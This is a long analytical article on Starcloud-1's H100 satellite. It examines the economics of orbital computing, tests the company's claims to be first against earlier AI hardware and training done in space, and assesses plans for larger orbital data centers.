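The other problem is delay. In the MCJ interview, Johnston gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a ship has left China for Taiwan. The imaging satellite has to wait until it passes a ground station and then send images of the whole strait. NVIDIA estimates that processing data in space can cut response times from hours to minutes for uses such as detecting wildfires and responding to distress signals.

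### Sending a ship's position instead of an image

A radar collecting data at Johnston's rate would produce 50 gigabytes in 10 seconds of observing the sea, during which the satellite would move about 70 kilometers over the surface. Transmitting that data at one gigabit per second would take 6 minutes and 40 seconds, which is most of a 10-minute pass.

If a computer in orbit finds the ship, the satellite needs to send only the ship's latitude, longitude, length and heading, the time, and a measure of how certain the detection is. This fits easily in a 100-byte message, which is 500 million times smaller than the original data. A slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second could carry it in less than a tenth of a second. The satellite can also send it right away through a satellite messaging service, so the customer does not have to wait for a ground station.

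If the satellite sends only a ship's position, a person on the ground cannot check the detection or look for ships that the software missed. The satellite could include a small picture of each ship. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels is about 250 kilobytes and takes 2 milliseconds to send at Johnston's downlink speed. The satellite could also send a coarser image of the whole area. Averaging each block of 10 by 10 pixels would shrink the 50 gigabytes to about half a gigabyte, which would take 4 seconds to send, and large ships would often still be visible.

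New Space Economy expects processing in orbit to pay off mainly for urgent searches through large amounts of data, and much less for customers who want complete archives. It also notes that operators would probably keep their existing ground systems as a backup, at least at first. They would then pay for both, so the orbital service would have to earn extra money, for example by letting them sell faster alerts.

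### A small processor on the imaging satellite

An operator could get most of these savings without Starcloud by putting a modest computer next to the radar or camera. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that imaging satellites lack the processing power for this, but some already do similar work. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 used a small vision chip to identify cloudy images so it would not waste its downlink on them. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) treats that mission as a pioneer in moving away from the usual "bent pipe" practice, in which satellites send all their raw data to the ground.

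The satellite YAM-9 provided a more direct comparison on April 16, 2026, when it used Gemma 3 to sort and describe its own images. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) presents the software, which came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Fernholz (2026) reported in *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* that when researchers asked the model to find infrastructure around railway hubs, for example, it did. The satellite carries an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a far less powerful computer than an H100, and the engineers had to trim the software to use less memory.

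An H100 card would run the same model roughly ten times as fast, because it reads its memory that much faster. The 4-billion-weight version would produce a 100-word description in about half a second instead of five. That hardly matters to a customer who has waited hours for an image. Smaller computers may also need less memory in future. Satlyt is testing Gemma on Jetson Nano boards, which are weaker still, and aims to cut the memory needed for some diagnostic tasks by more than 90 percent, according to Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma*.

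Radar is harder, because the computer has to turn the raw echoes into an image before it can look for ships. At two bytes per sample, 5 gigabytes per second is 2.5 billion samples per second. Standard methods need roughly 400 arithmetic operations per sample, or about a trillion operations per second. A Jetson AGX Orin can in theory do about 5 trillion per second, though real programs often reach only a tenth to a fifth of the maximum. By this rough estimate, processing the data would take one to two times as long as collecting it. Since the radar is off for most of the orbit, the Jetson could catch up.

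So an H100 is not necessary for finding ships, at least with standard methods. It would be more useful for jobs that a small computer cannot do, such as running a model with tens of billions of weights or combining images from several satellites. Sharing one large computer could also make sense if each customer needs it only occasionally. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) puts the H100 satellite at the most powerful end of a range of onboard computers, and small vision chips like the one on Φ-sat-1 among the modest ones.

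### The need for laser links

A small processor on the imaging satellite also avoids moving the raw data to another spacecraft. Starcloud's service depends on that transfer, and Starcloud-1 has not demonstrated it. Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud-2 would carry three laser terminals, which could connect to customers' satellites directly or through a relay network. For direct links, he said, Starcloud would need several satellites so that at least one was always in view of the customer.

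Johnston's example for Sequoia Capital was a customer who sends 10 terabytes of ocean data and gets back the location of one vessel. The table shows how long sending the 10 terabytes would take at different speeds. Starlink's small laser terminal is designed to reach the 25-gigabit speed at distances up to 4,000 kilometers, according to Design Development Today's *Muon Space to Integrate SpaceX's Starlink Space Lasers*.

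| Link | Speed | Time to send 10 terabytes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radio to the ground, in Johnston's example | 1 Gbit/s | 22 hours of contact |
| Laser speed in Capella's planned test | 2.5 Gbit/s | 8.9 hours |
| Starlink's small laser terminal | 25 Gbit/s | 53 minutes |
| Fastest Starlink satellite lasers | 200 Gbit/s | 7 minutes |

With 10 minutes of contact per orbit, the radio would need almost nine days to send all the data, so lasers would be a large improvement. But at the speed planned for its test, Capella's terminal would still send data 16 times slower than the radar in Johnston's example produces it. Its main advantage over radio would be the ability to transmit throughout the orbit, if another satellite were always in view.

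The satellites that most need help with processing are often older ones without a good computer, but those usually lack a laser terminal too. Starcloud will therefore mostly serve new satellites, whose designers can choose to add a laser terminal, a small AI computer or both.

A laser terminal also makes it easier to send raw data to Earth. The imaging satellite can pass its data to a relay network such as Starlink, which forwards it to any available ground station. Johnston replies that the radio link to the ground remains a bottleneck because it is much slower than the lasers between satellites. That is true of a single radio link, but a large network can spread the data over many satellites and ground stations. Orbital processing would then be worth paying for only when the network is too busy or expensive to carry the raw data, or when the customer cannot wait for it to arrive.

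## Which of the claimed firsts are right, and who has checked them?

Starcloud-1 almost certainly carried the first H100 in space, and its Shakespeare model was probably the first language model trained there. The broader claims are wrong because other teams had already put a data-center GPU in orbit, trained AI models on satellites and run a language model on the International Space Station. The H100's peak speed is about 12 to 15 times that of a GPU that reached the station in 2021, not 100 times.

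Anyone can search public records for earlier cases, but only data from the satellite can confirm what the H100 did in orbit, and Starcloud still holds nearly all of that data.

### The first H100 and the first data-center GPU

Before the launch, Nvidia's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space* called the flight the H100's "cosmic debut". Nvidia makes the chip and would probably have heard of an earlier flight. The article includes a video of an engineer inspecting the satellite, with the H100 inside a silver module. Independent trackers recorded the launch. Together, this is good evidence that an H100 reached orbit, and no earlier case is publicly known.

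NVIDIA also described the flight as the first time "a state-of-the-art, data center-class GPU" would be in space. By August 2026, "state-of-the-art" had disappeared from the claim. The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* incorrectly described the H100 as the first data-center-grade GPU to reach orbit.

Spaceborne Computer-2, the successor to the HPE computer that lost nine drives, went to the space station in February 2021. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise accelerates space exploration* (2021) says the computer had GPUs for image processing and machine learning. Techzine identifies the graphics card as an Nvidia T4, in a server that HPE also sold to customers on the ground. Nvidia introduced the T4 in 2018 for inference in data centers, and cloud companies have rented out large numbers of them.

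Adding "state-of-the-art" makes the claim only a little more accurate. The T4 was about two and a half years old when it flew, while the H100 was more than three and a half, and Nvidia was already selling the next generation, Blackwell. But the T4 was a small, low-power card even when new, and the H100 had been the most powerful GPU of its generation. It would be fair to call the H100 the first top-of-the-range data-center GPU in space. It may also be the first data-center GPU of any kind on an uncrewed satellite, although the chips on some Chinese satellites are hard to identify.

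### A hundred times more powerful than what?

The sources use the factor of 100 for different comparisons. Johnston compared the H100 with "any GPU that has been in space before". Starcloud's web page widens the comparison to "GPU or AI compute", which also covers AI chips that are not GPUs. Before the launch, NVIDIA compared the satellite with "any previous space-based operation", which would include missions with many computers. None of these sources names the earlier hardware or explains how to measure the difference.

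Chipmakers rate AI hardware in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The same chip's rating can vary severalfold depending on the number format and whether the rating assumes sparsity. A chip can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With sparsity, recent Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications if two out of every four weights are zero, which doubles the rated speed. Most models don't have this pattern of zeros unless they are specially prepared, so the "dense" rating, which assumes no skipping, is usually closer to real use.

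The University of Tübingen lists both versions of the H100 for users of its computing cluster. With 8-bit numbers and sparsity, the card reaches 3,026 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and the SXM module reaches 3,958. Without sparsity, both figures are halved. NVIDIA rates the Jetson AGX Orin, its most powerful Jetson board of that generation, at 275 TOPS with sparsity and 138 without. The H100 is therefore 11 to 14 times as fast, with or without sparsity.

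The table shows the same calculation for other hardware. Each comparison uses the same number format and treatment of sparsity for both sides. The last two columns show how many times faster the H100 is.

| Earlier hardware | Nvidia's rating | In orbit before Starcloud-1? | H100 card | H100 SXM module |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| T4 | 130 TOPS, dense | Yes, from 2021 | 12 | 15 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 TOPS, sparse | Unclear | 11 | 14 |
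| Jetson AGX Xavier | 32 TOPS, dense | Unclear | 47 | 62 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, revised rating | 67 TOPS, sparse | Unclear | 45 | 59 |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 21 TOPS, dense | Yes, from 2023 | 72 | 94 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, original rating | 40 TOPS, sparse | Unclear | 76 | 99 |
| Jetson TX2 NX | 1.33 trillion 16-bit operations per second | Yes, by 2025 | 570 | 740 |

Two of these boards give a factor close to 100. The Orin Nano gives 99 at its original rating of 40 TOPS, which Connect Tech, a maker of equipment for Jetson boards, still lists. But NVIDIA now rates the board at 67 TOPS, which lowers the factor to 59. The Xavier NX gives 94 and is a more natural baseline, because the Australian company Spiral Blue flew one on a small satellite in January 2023. Mistakenly dividing the H100 card's sparse rating by the AGX Xavier's dense rating also gives a factor close to 100, at 95.

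The H100 was about 100 times as fast as some of the boards on small satellites. But a comparison with "any" earlier GPU has to use the fastest one, and the H100 was only 12 to 15 times as fast as the T4. The 100-times claim is therefore too high whether or not an AGX Orin had flown by then. *Learning in Orbit* lists a Jetson on Planet Labs' Pelican-2, launched in January 2025, but does not give the model.

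About 105 of the AGX Orin's 275 TOPS come from two small accelerators outside its GPU. Counting only the GPU favors Starcloud, but it raises the factor only to between 18 and 23, still far below 100.

Much of the H100's speed advantage over the T4 comes from using more electricity. The T4 draws at most 70 watts and the H100 card about 350, so the H100 does only about 2.3 times as much work per joule. Work per joule matters on this satellite because its batteries and cooling limit it to short runs.

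### Computing power on the Chinese satellites

Starcloud fares even worse in a comparison with all earlier AI computing in space. On May 14, 2025, almost six months before Starcloud-1 launched, China put 12 satellites into orbit for its Three-Body Computing Constellation. According to *From Earth to orbit* (Zhao, 2025), ADA Space, a Chengdu startup also known as GuoXing Aerospace, supplied the satellites, and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, supplied their AI computers. Laser links of up to 100 gigabits per second connect the satellites.

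Zhao puts the 12 satellites' combined power at 5 POPS, or 5,000 TOPS, which is more than even the sparse rating of the faster H100. Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* reports 744 TOPS per satellite, which would total about 8,900. Perhaps only some of the satellites reach 744, or Zhao's total leaves some of them out.

If one satellite does have 744 TOPS, an H100 is at most about five times as fast. If 744 is a dense rating, the H100 is only 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast. These are the developers' own figures, and the number format is unclear, so they deserve as much caution as Starcloud's. But they would have to be far too high for the claimed factor of 100 to be right.

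### The first AI model trained in space

Starcloud's page reproduces a CNBC headline saying the company "trains first AI model in space". Feedbagel's *Nvidia-backed Starcloud Trains First AI Model in Space*, a summary of the CNBC article, repeats the claim. The claim is wrong, because an AI model had already been trained in space about three years earlier.

*Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a cloud detector trained partly aboard ION SCV004, a satellite that the Italian company D-Orbit launched in January 2022. The team trained a larger network on the ground to compress each small square of a satellite image into 128 numbers. On the satellite, they then trained a classifier to detect from those numbers whether the square contained cloud. The classifier had 129 weights, one for each number and one constant.

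The satellite trained the classifier on 1,305 image squares. On squares it had not seen, the classifier found about 95 percent of the cloudy ones, and about 97 percent of the squares it marked as cloudy were cloudy. The University of Oxford's *Researchers successfully train a machine learning model in outer space* (2023) says the team sent up the code in autumn 2022 and the training took about 1.5 seconds, including compressing the images. The European Space Agency (ESA) called the training a world first.

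Even that may not have been the first case. ESA's OPS-SAT, a small satellite that outside teams could use for software experiments, had been in orbit since December 2019. *Learning in Orbit* credits it with the first retraining of an onboard AI model on live flight data. ESA's *On-board Software as a Service for Machine Learning* (2022) describes a training program that had so far run only on a ground copy of the satellite's computer, but it also mentions an earlier experiment called OrbitAI. A presentation from the following month, ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022), covers the first flight tests of a control system designed to learn on board. It is unclear which team trained the first model, but all of the OPS-SAT experiments came before Starcloud-1, because the satellite burned up in the atmosphere in May 2024.

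Starcloud was not the first to train a model on a GPU in orbit either. The Caltech and Aerospace Corporation team behind *Learning in Orbit* did so on August 8, 2025, on a CubeSat, a small satellite built to a standard size. They used its Jetson TX2 NX to train a network to pick out the Moon in thermal images. The team had prepared the network on the ground, then uploaded labels for 40 images taken in orbit. After about 13 minutes of training, the network scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the Moon's outline. The satellite later used this model to turn itself toward the Moon.

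| Satellite | When it trained | Hardware | Weights trained | Training time |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ION SCV004 | Around autumn 2022 | Small CPU and Intel vision chip | 129 | 1.5 seconds |
| Caltech and Aerospace CubeSat | August 8, 2025 | Jetson TX2 NX | About 1 million (estimate) | 13 minutes |
| Starcloud-1 | By December 10, 2025 | H100 | 10.65 million, if it used the standard example | Not published |

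The Caltech and Aerospace team claims only the first GPU training on a free-flying spacecraft, based on public information. The limit is sensible because someone may have done it earlier on the space station. When Spaceborne Computer-2 returned there in January 2024, HPE (2024) announced an experiment that would train machine-learning models on board. The announcement describes only the plan, so it doesn't show whether the training took place or used a GPU.

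### The first language model trained in space

On its own page, Starcloud makes the narrower claim that Starcloud-1 was the first spacecraft "to train an LLM". This is probably right if "large" is read loosely, since the known earlier cases of training in orbit involved image classifiers, control systems and fault detection, not language. *Learning in Orbit*, whose team had good reason to look for rivals, describes the Starcloud run as training "a small language model" and lists no earlier one. The team relied on published reports of the run, so the paper supports Starcloud's claim to be first but does not independently confirm that the run happened.

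Starcloud has not disclosed whether it trained a tiny model from scratch or fine-tuned a larger one already trained on English text on the ground, so the most defensible wording is that Starcloud reported the first training of a language model in orbit.

### The first language model run in space

In his full message on Starcloud's page, Andrej Karpathy calls nanoGPT "the first LLM to train and inference in space". It may be the first model to have done both there, but another language model had already run in space at least 16 months earlier.

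On August 1, 2024, Booz Allen (2024), a US government contractor, announced that it had run a language model on the space station's Spaceborne Computer-2. After uploading the model, the team ran it four more times with new questions. The system used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model with the question. Booz Allen believed it was the first large language model in space, and no earlier case is publicly known.

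A Chinese satellite may have followed within two months. China Daily (2024) reported that ADA Space tested an "AI large model" 13 times between September 25 and October 5, on a satellite launched on September 24. The tests included several types of question. The company did not name the model, and in China "large model" usually means a language model but can also mean one for images. If it was a language model, Starcloud-1 was not the first free-flying satellite to run one either.

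Booz Allen's next system was Space Llama, a version of Meta's openly downloadable model Llama 3.2. It was meant to help astronauts find answers in technical manuals without contacting the ground. Reim's *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station* reports that a test on April 24, 2025 found it "fully functional". Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025) lists CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, among the components. Space Llama therefore probably ran on the station computer's Nvidia GPU, six months before Starcloud-1 launched.

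Booz Allen's statements also need checking. The company says safeguards "guarantee" that Space Llama will never hallucinate (make up an answer), which no one can promise for a language model. But its claim to have run a language model in 2024 does not depend on that guarantee, and HPE, which operated the computer, supported the announcement.

Each Three-Body satellite carried an AI model with 8 billion weights at launch, according to Live Science. ADA Space later sent up Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) reported that answers came back within two minutes of questions being sent from the ground. ARY News' *Alibaba’s Qwen-3 becomes first AI model to operate in orbit* dates Qwen3's run to November 2025, so it may have come before or after Starcloud first ran Gemma.

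That headline is wrong for the same reason as the broad claims about Starcloud. ADA Space's own claim was much narrower. Its executive vice-president, Wang Yabo, called it the first deployment of a general-purpose large model "from ground control to an operational satellite constellation in orbit". This excludes the space station, single satellites and models loaded before launch. A claim this narrow could well be true, but it does little to establish who first ran a language model in space.

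Starcloud may still have been the first to run Gemma in orbit, since the Gemma run on YAM-9 came in April 2026, four months after Starcloud's announcement. Demis Hassabis's message, which began "First LLM contact from space", is accurate if it means only that Starcloud was the first to run Gemma there.

### Congratulations and Nvidia's review

Starcloud's page presents messages from Karpathy, Hassabis and Eric Schmidt under the heading "Endorsed by the best". Schmidt, a former head of Google who now runs the rocket company Relativity Space, called the flight "a seriously cool achievement". All three messages congratulate Starcloud on its announcement, and none mentions examining any data. Karpathy wrote nanoGPT and Hassabis's company made Gemma, so they know the software well, but they can't tell from that what happened on the satellite.

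Nvidia's review is stronger evidence. According to The Next Web, Johnston said Nvidia invested in August 2026 because of Starcloud-1's flight data and did more technical checking than any venture investor. Nvidia's engineers would know what an H100's temperature, power and error readings should look like. The company also had money at stake, reportedly $25 million, a figure from one unnamed person that neither company has confirmed.

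But the public knows about this review only from Johnston. The funding announcement did not quote Nvidia, and nobody has said which data its engineers saw. They may have looked mainly at whether the hardware survived and whether a later design would work, which would not require checking the Shakespeare run or searching for earlier cases. Nvidia also isn't a disinterested reviewer, because it sells the chip, supported Starcloud before the launch, and is developing a space version of its newer Vera Rubin hardware with the company.

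In the same August article, The Next Web wrote of Starcloud's firsts that "nobody has verified them from outside". That is fair for the computing results but too sweeping for the launch, which outsiders recorded. There is no particular reason to think Starcloud invented the results. The Shakespeare run was an easy job for a working H100, and faking it would have risked the company's reputation for little gain. The results are plausible, but that doesn't verify them or show how well the hardware worked.

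### What Starcloud could release

The Moon experiment is a useful example of how to publish such results. *Learning in Orbit* gives the dates of the experiments and plots the GPU's temperature and load second by second, along with the model's score as it trained. The GPU warmed by one to four degrees during training, although its temperature was generally falling because the satellite was in the Earth's shadow. The team also reported that its first attempt to track the Moon crashed and that a wrong setting in early runs made the satellite turn twice as far as it should have. Růžička and colleagues released their code.

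Starcloud could let anyone test the Shakespeare model and repeat the training run on the ground by publishing the settings, the training text, the starting weights, the loss at each step and the finished model. A model the size of the standard example is about 43 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, so the satellite could send it down in about six minutes even at one megabit per second.

A model file cannot prove where the training took place, since a computer on the ground could produce the same one. To show that it happened in orbit, Starcloud would need to add time-stamped readings of the GPU's power use, the battery voltage and the temperature at several points in the wax. The wax temperature should level off near the melting point during a run and again during recovery. The batteries should recharge only in sunlight, at times that outsiders can calculate from public orbit data. These readings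 could be faked, but that would take much more work than making the claim in a press release, and a mistake would be easy to find.

Checking the Gemma claim requires only the exact version of the model, the prompts, the full answers and the time each answer took. Checking the factor of 100 requires no flight data, just the name of the earlier chip and the ratings that Starcloud compared.

Error counts would be the most useful data Starcloud could release for other engineers. An H100 counts the memory errors it has corrected and those it could not correct. Starcloud could publish these totals with the hours the chip was on, every unplanned restart and its cause, and the details of the A6000's failure. The hours are essential because a device can spend most of its time in orbit switched off. The Caltech and Aerospace team's drive had been on for only about 45 hours after a year in space.

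It would be better still if someone else examined the original files, because a company can choose to publish only its best runs. Nvidia may already have seen enough to do this. A customer such as Capella could also process the same radar data on the ground and report whether the results matched.

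## What did the flight leave untested for data centers in space?

Starcloud-1 showed that an H100 can reach orbit and compute there for short periods. A working data center in orbit would have to run thousands of such chips around the clock for about five years, with fast links to its users, at a cost that competes with data centers on the ground, and the flight tested none of this. Starcloud's next satellites, due in 2027, should show whether the company can power and cool chips continuously. It will take longer to learn whether the cost can compete, because that depends mostly on Starship.

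| What a data center needs | What Starcloud-1 did | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous power | Ran largely on batteries, probably for minutes at a time | Starcloud-2 |
| Continuous heat removal | Stored the heat in melting wax | Starcloud-2 |
| Fast links | No known link except ordinary radio | Starcloud-2's laser terminals |
| Many chips working together | Carried one H100 and a few smaller GPUs | Starcloud-2, on a small scale |
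| Years of service | Reported on three to five months of chip reliability | Several satellites over about five years |
| Competitive cost | Cost $2 million to $3 million for one H100 | Starcloud-3, in 2028 or later |

### Starcloud-2 and continuous cooling

Starcloud-2 is about a year behind its earlier schedule. In March 2026, the company was still preparing to launch it that year, according to Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans*. By August, Starcloud had booked two 8-kilowatt satellites of this type on rideshare flights in 2027, The Next Web reported.

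The new satellites replace the wax with a liquid. A pump pushes it through custom heat sinks next to the GPUs, where it warms up, and then out to a large radiator that unfolds after launch. The cooled liquid then flows back to the chips. If the liquid is similar to car coolant and warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips, the pump has to move roughly 14 liters per minute to carry away 8 kilowatts of heat.

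At 50°C, Starcloud-2 needs about 14 square meters of radiating surface, or a panel half that size that radiates from both sides. A radiator facing straight down, where it absorbs the most heat from the Earth, would need about 22 square meters of surface.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the system works in thermal and vacuum chambers and that Starcloud now has to prove it in orbit. A chamber can reproduce the vacuum and temperatures of orbit well, but it is less suited to testing how a large, light panel unfolds in weightlessness. It also can't show whether a pump will run for five years or how often tiny meteoroids will puncture a coolant line. Starcloud-1's wax had none of these weaknesses, so the flight provided little evidence about them.

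Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also said in March 2026 that engineers still had to solve cooling in a vacuum, The Jerusalem Post reported. Johnston considers the problem "pretty easily solvable". Forethought largely agrees, and estimates that cooling hardware would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the cost of an orbital data center. But that estimate relies on carbon-fiber radiators that are still unproven.

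Starcloud-2 will be a modest test of many chips working together. Its eight kilowatts of power is a little less than a single server with eight H100s can draw on the ground. Johnston called the design "rack-scale" in the interview with McKinsey, but a modern rack of 72 GPUs draws about 15 times as much.

The links should improve more. In May 2026, Starcloud signed a contract for more than 50 of Starlink's small laser terminals, to go on more than 25 spacecraft. The links will not be the bottleneck for text, because one terminal, at 25 gigabits per second, could in theory carry almost 8 million chatbot conversations at once. Each conversation needs only 3,200 bits per second if the chatbot writes 100 tokens per second at about four bytes per token.

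### Starcloud-3: 200 kilowatts in three tons

Starcloud-3 is the first design that Johnston expects to compete with data centers on the ground. Each satellite would supply 200 kilowatts and weigh about three tons. Fifty would fit in one Starship, which would release them through a narrow slot in its side. Johnston gave McKinsey a date of 2028 but said it could slip to 2029 or 2030.

The table compares the three designs. The areas are estimates based on a radiator at 50°C that radiates from one side and silicon solar cells that convert 20 percent of the sunlight into electricity.

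| | Starcloud-1 | Starcloud-2 | Starcloud-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Continuous power | 80–100 W (estimate) | 8 kW | 200 kW |
| Radiator area | 0.14–0.18 m² | 14 m² | 360 m² |
| Solar panel area | 0.3–0.4 m² | 29 m² | 735 m² |
| Satellite mass per continuous kilowatt | 600–750 kg | Unclear | 15 kg |

The solar panels for one Starcloud-3 would cover nearly three tennis courts, which fits Johnston's description of "several", and the radiator would cover more than one court.

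The last row shows that Starcloud-3, the final design, has to supply 40 to 50 times as much continuous power per kilogram as Starcloud-1. Radiators like those on the International Space Station would weigh about 15 tons for 200 kilowatts, five times the planned weight of the whole satellite. Forethought estimates that modern designs would weigh between 0.6 and 1.2 tons. Solar panels that produce 150 watts per kilogram, a good figure for large flexible arrays, would add 1.3 tons.

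The computer might weigh half a ton. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, a 72-GPU rack designed for space, has a third of the size and weight of the ground version, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), and recent ground racks of this kind weigh roughly 1.5 tons. These parts add up to 2.4 to 3 tons without the structure, shielding, propulsion and lasers. Three tons therefore looks possible, but only with radiators near the light end of Forethought's range.

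Johnston has mentioned heat pumps as a way to shrink the radiator. A heat pump works like a refrigerator, using electricity to move heat from the chips' 60°C liquid to a radiator at 100°C. Without one, shedding 200 kilowatts at 60°C takes about 320 square meters of radiator. A pump half as efficient as physics allows needs another 48 kilowatts of electricity, which also ends up as heat, so the radiator has to shed 248 kilowatts. At 100°C, that takes about 250 square meters. The pump saves about 70 square meters of radiator but requires about 175 more square meters of solar panels, so it helps only if radiators are much heavier than panels per square meter.

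### The application for 88,000 satellites

In February 2026, Starcloud asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to 88,000 satellites. The company says they would provide 20 gigawatts of computing, though at exactly 200 kilowatts each, the total would be 17.6 gigawatts. As of August, the FCC had not approved the plan.

Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, which accompanies the application, describes orbits up to 850 kilometers high. The company chose them to get as much sunlight as possible while limiting radiation and drag. They are lower than the 1,200 kilometers Johnston mentioned in December 2025, so they should be easier on the chips, though still harsher than Starcloud-1's orbit.

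Sunlight is not quite continuous at 850 kilometers, even in a dawn-dusk orbit. The Earth's axis is tilted, so for about ten weeks around one solstice each satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, for up to about 16 minutes (an estimate from simple geometry). A satellite running at 200 kilowatts would need 53 kilowatt-hours of stored energy to get through the longest shadow, and the batteries might weigh 350 kilograms or more.

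Starcloud told the FCC that its batteries would be small, so the satellites will probably slow down or pause when they are in Earth's shadow. Over a year, they would lose an average of only about 2 percent of their computing time. No more than about a sixth of the satellites would be in shadow at once, and the others could take over some of their work.

Dead satellites are a bigger concern. A working Starcloud satellite would use its engines to descend and burn up at the end of its life. According to the company's analysis, one that failed at 850 kilometers would take 16.2 years to come down by itself. Starcloud puts the chance of successful disposal at no less than 99 percent and aims for more than 99.9 percent. If disposal failed for 1 percent of 88,000 satellites, 880 dead spacecraft would remain in orbit, each with solar panels the size of several tennis courts. A 0.1 percent failure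 rate would leave 88. If the satellites last five years, each set of replacements would add more dead spacecraft.

Starcloud would also have to build satellites much faster than it has announced. Johnston wants to produce 100 a week, or 5,200 a year. If each satellite lasts five years, that rate could sustain at most 26,000 satellites, which would provide about 5.2 gigawatts. Keeping 88,000 in orbit would take about 340 new satellites a week and 352 Starship launches a year, almost one a day. In August 2026, the company had 25 employees and was moving into a larger factory in Woodinville, Washington.

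### Investors and Nvidia's new hardware

The flight seems to have helped Starcloud raise money. In March 2026, the company announced that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firms Benchmark and EQT Ventures. In August it added $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, which brought its total funding to $450 million. Nvidia and Cisco joined as investors, and Johnston attributes Nvidia's decision to the data from Starcloud-1.

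That is plausible, because Nvidia has a direct interest in how its chips behave in orbit. But Starcloud's valuation doubled between March and August, even though the company had announced its main results the previous December and its next launch had slipped. The general rush into orbital computing probably explains more of that increase than the flight. Investors can also reasonably bet on a plan that is unlikely to work if the possible profit is large enough, so the valuation is weak evidence about the engineering.

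On March 16, 2026, Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, which was developed specifically for orbit and is based on the generation of chips after Blackwell. NVIDIA (2026) lists Starcloud and five other companies as users of its computing platforms in space. The module should deliver up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100, according to Payload's *Nvidia Unveils New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers*. Starcloud is helping to develop it and hopes to fly one in late 2028.

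SpaceX may be the first to test what Starcloud-1 did not. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for space that it designed with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). It holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and SpaceX intends to launch the first one in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*). Kyber Galaxy will go into SpaceX's Starmind satellites and possibly into other companies' spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

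It is unclear how much Starcloud-1 contributed to this design. Nvidia had the flight data by August, but its partner SpaceX also had long experience running ordinary electronics on thousands of Starlink satellites. Nvidia now offers a smaller version of Kyber Galaxy, with performance comparable to a four-GPU system. Judging by its size, this may be what became of the Space-1 module, but that is a guess.

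Nvidia supplies only the computer, and its partners have to provide the spacecraft, solar panels, cooling, communications and launch. Johnston wants Starcloud to work in a similar way, selling power, cooling and connectivity to customers who bring their own chips. He compares this to Equinix, which rents out space in data centers. At first, though, he expects to offer computing time, because "nobody's going to trust us with their chips" until the system has worked a few times. Starcloud-1 therefore did the least to test the parts that Starcloud wants to sell, since later satellites will use a different cooling system and far larger solar panels.

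A Starcloud payload will also travel to lunar orbit in 2028 on a Firefly spacecraft, according to *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026). The Earth's magnetic field offers little protection from radiation there, so the flight could provide more information about radiation than Starcloud-1 has. It will provide little information about the cost of a data center near the Earth.

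### How cheap does launch have to be?

Johnston's economic argument starts with solar power. The operator of a solar-powered data center on the ground has to pay for land with a building permit, solar cells, and batteries or backup power for the night. In orbit, the data center needs no land and only small batteries, and Johnston says each square meter of panel produces eight times as much energy. The main extra cost is launch, for which Johnston puts the break-even price at about $500 per kilogram, or closer to $1,000 if land keeps getting more expensive.

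Forethought's cost model is less favorable. It estimates that the launch price would have to fall from about $1,500 per kilogram to about $250 for orbital solar power alone to match the cost of off-grid solar power on the ground, and to about $100 for a complete orbital data center to match the cost of one on the ground. Forethought also estimates that a panel in orbit produces three to five times the energy of the same panel at a sunny site on the ground, which is lower than Johnston's factor of eight because his figure fits a cloudier site.

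The table shows Forethought's estimates of what one gigawatt of computing costs over five years. Every total includes the same $25.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment.

| Scenario | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | 42.5 |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
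| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

The two cheaper orbital scenarios also assume lighter servers, so the launch price does not explain the whole difference.

Johnston's figures suggest why the two break-even prices are so far apart. He told McKinsey that the infrastructure around the chips costs $12 million to $15 million per megawatt on the ground and less than $5 million in space, though the space figure seems to leave out launch. Starcloud-3 would weigh 15 tons per megawatt, so launching it at $500 per kilogram would add $7.5 million per megawatt. The total of about $12.5 million is roughly the cost on the ground, which agrees with Johnston's claim.

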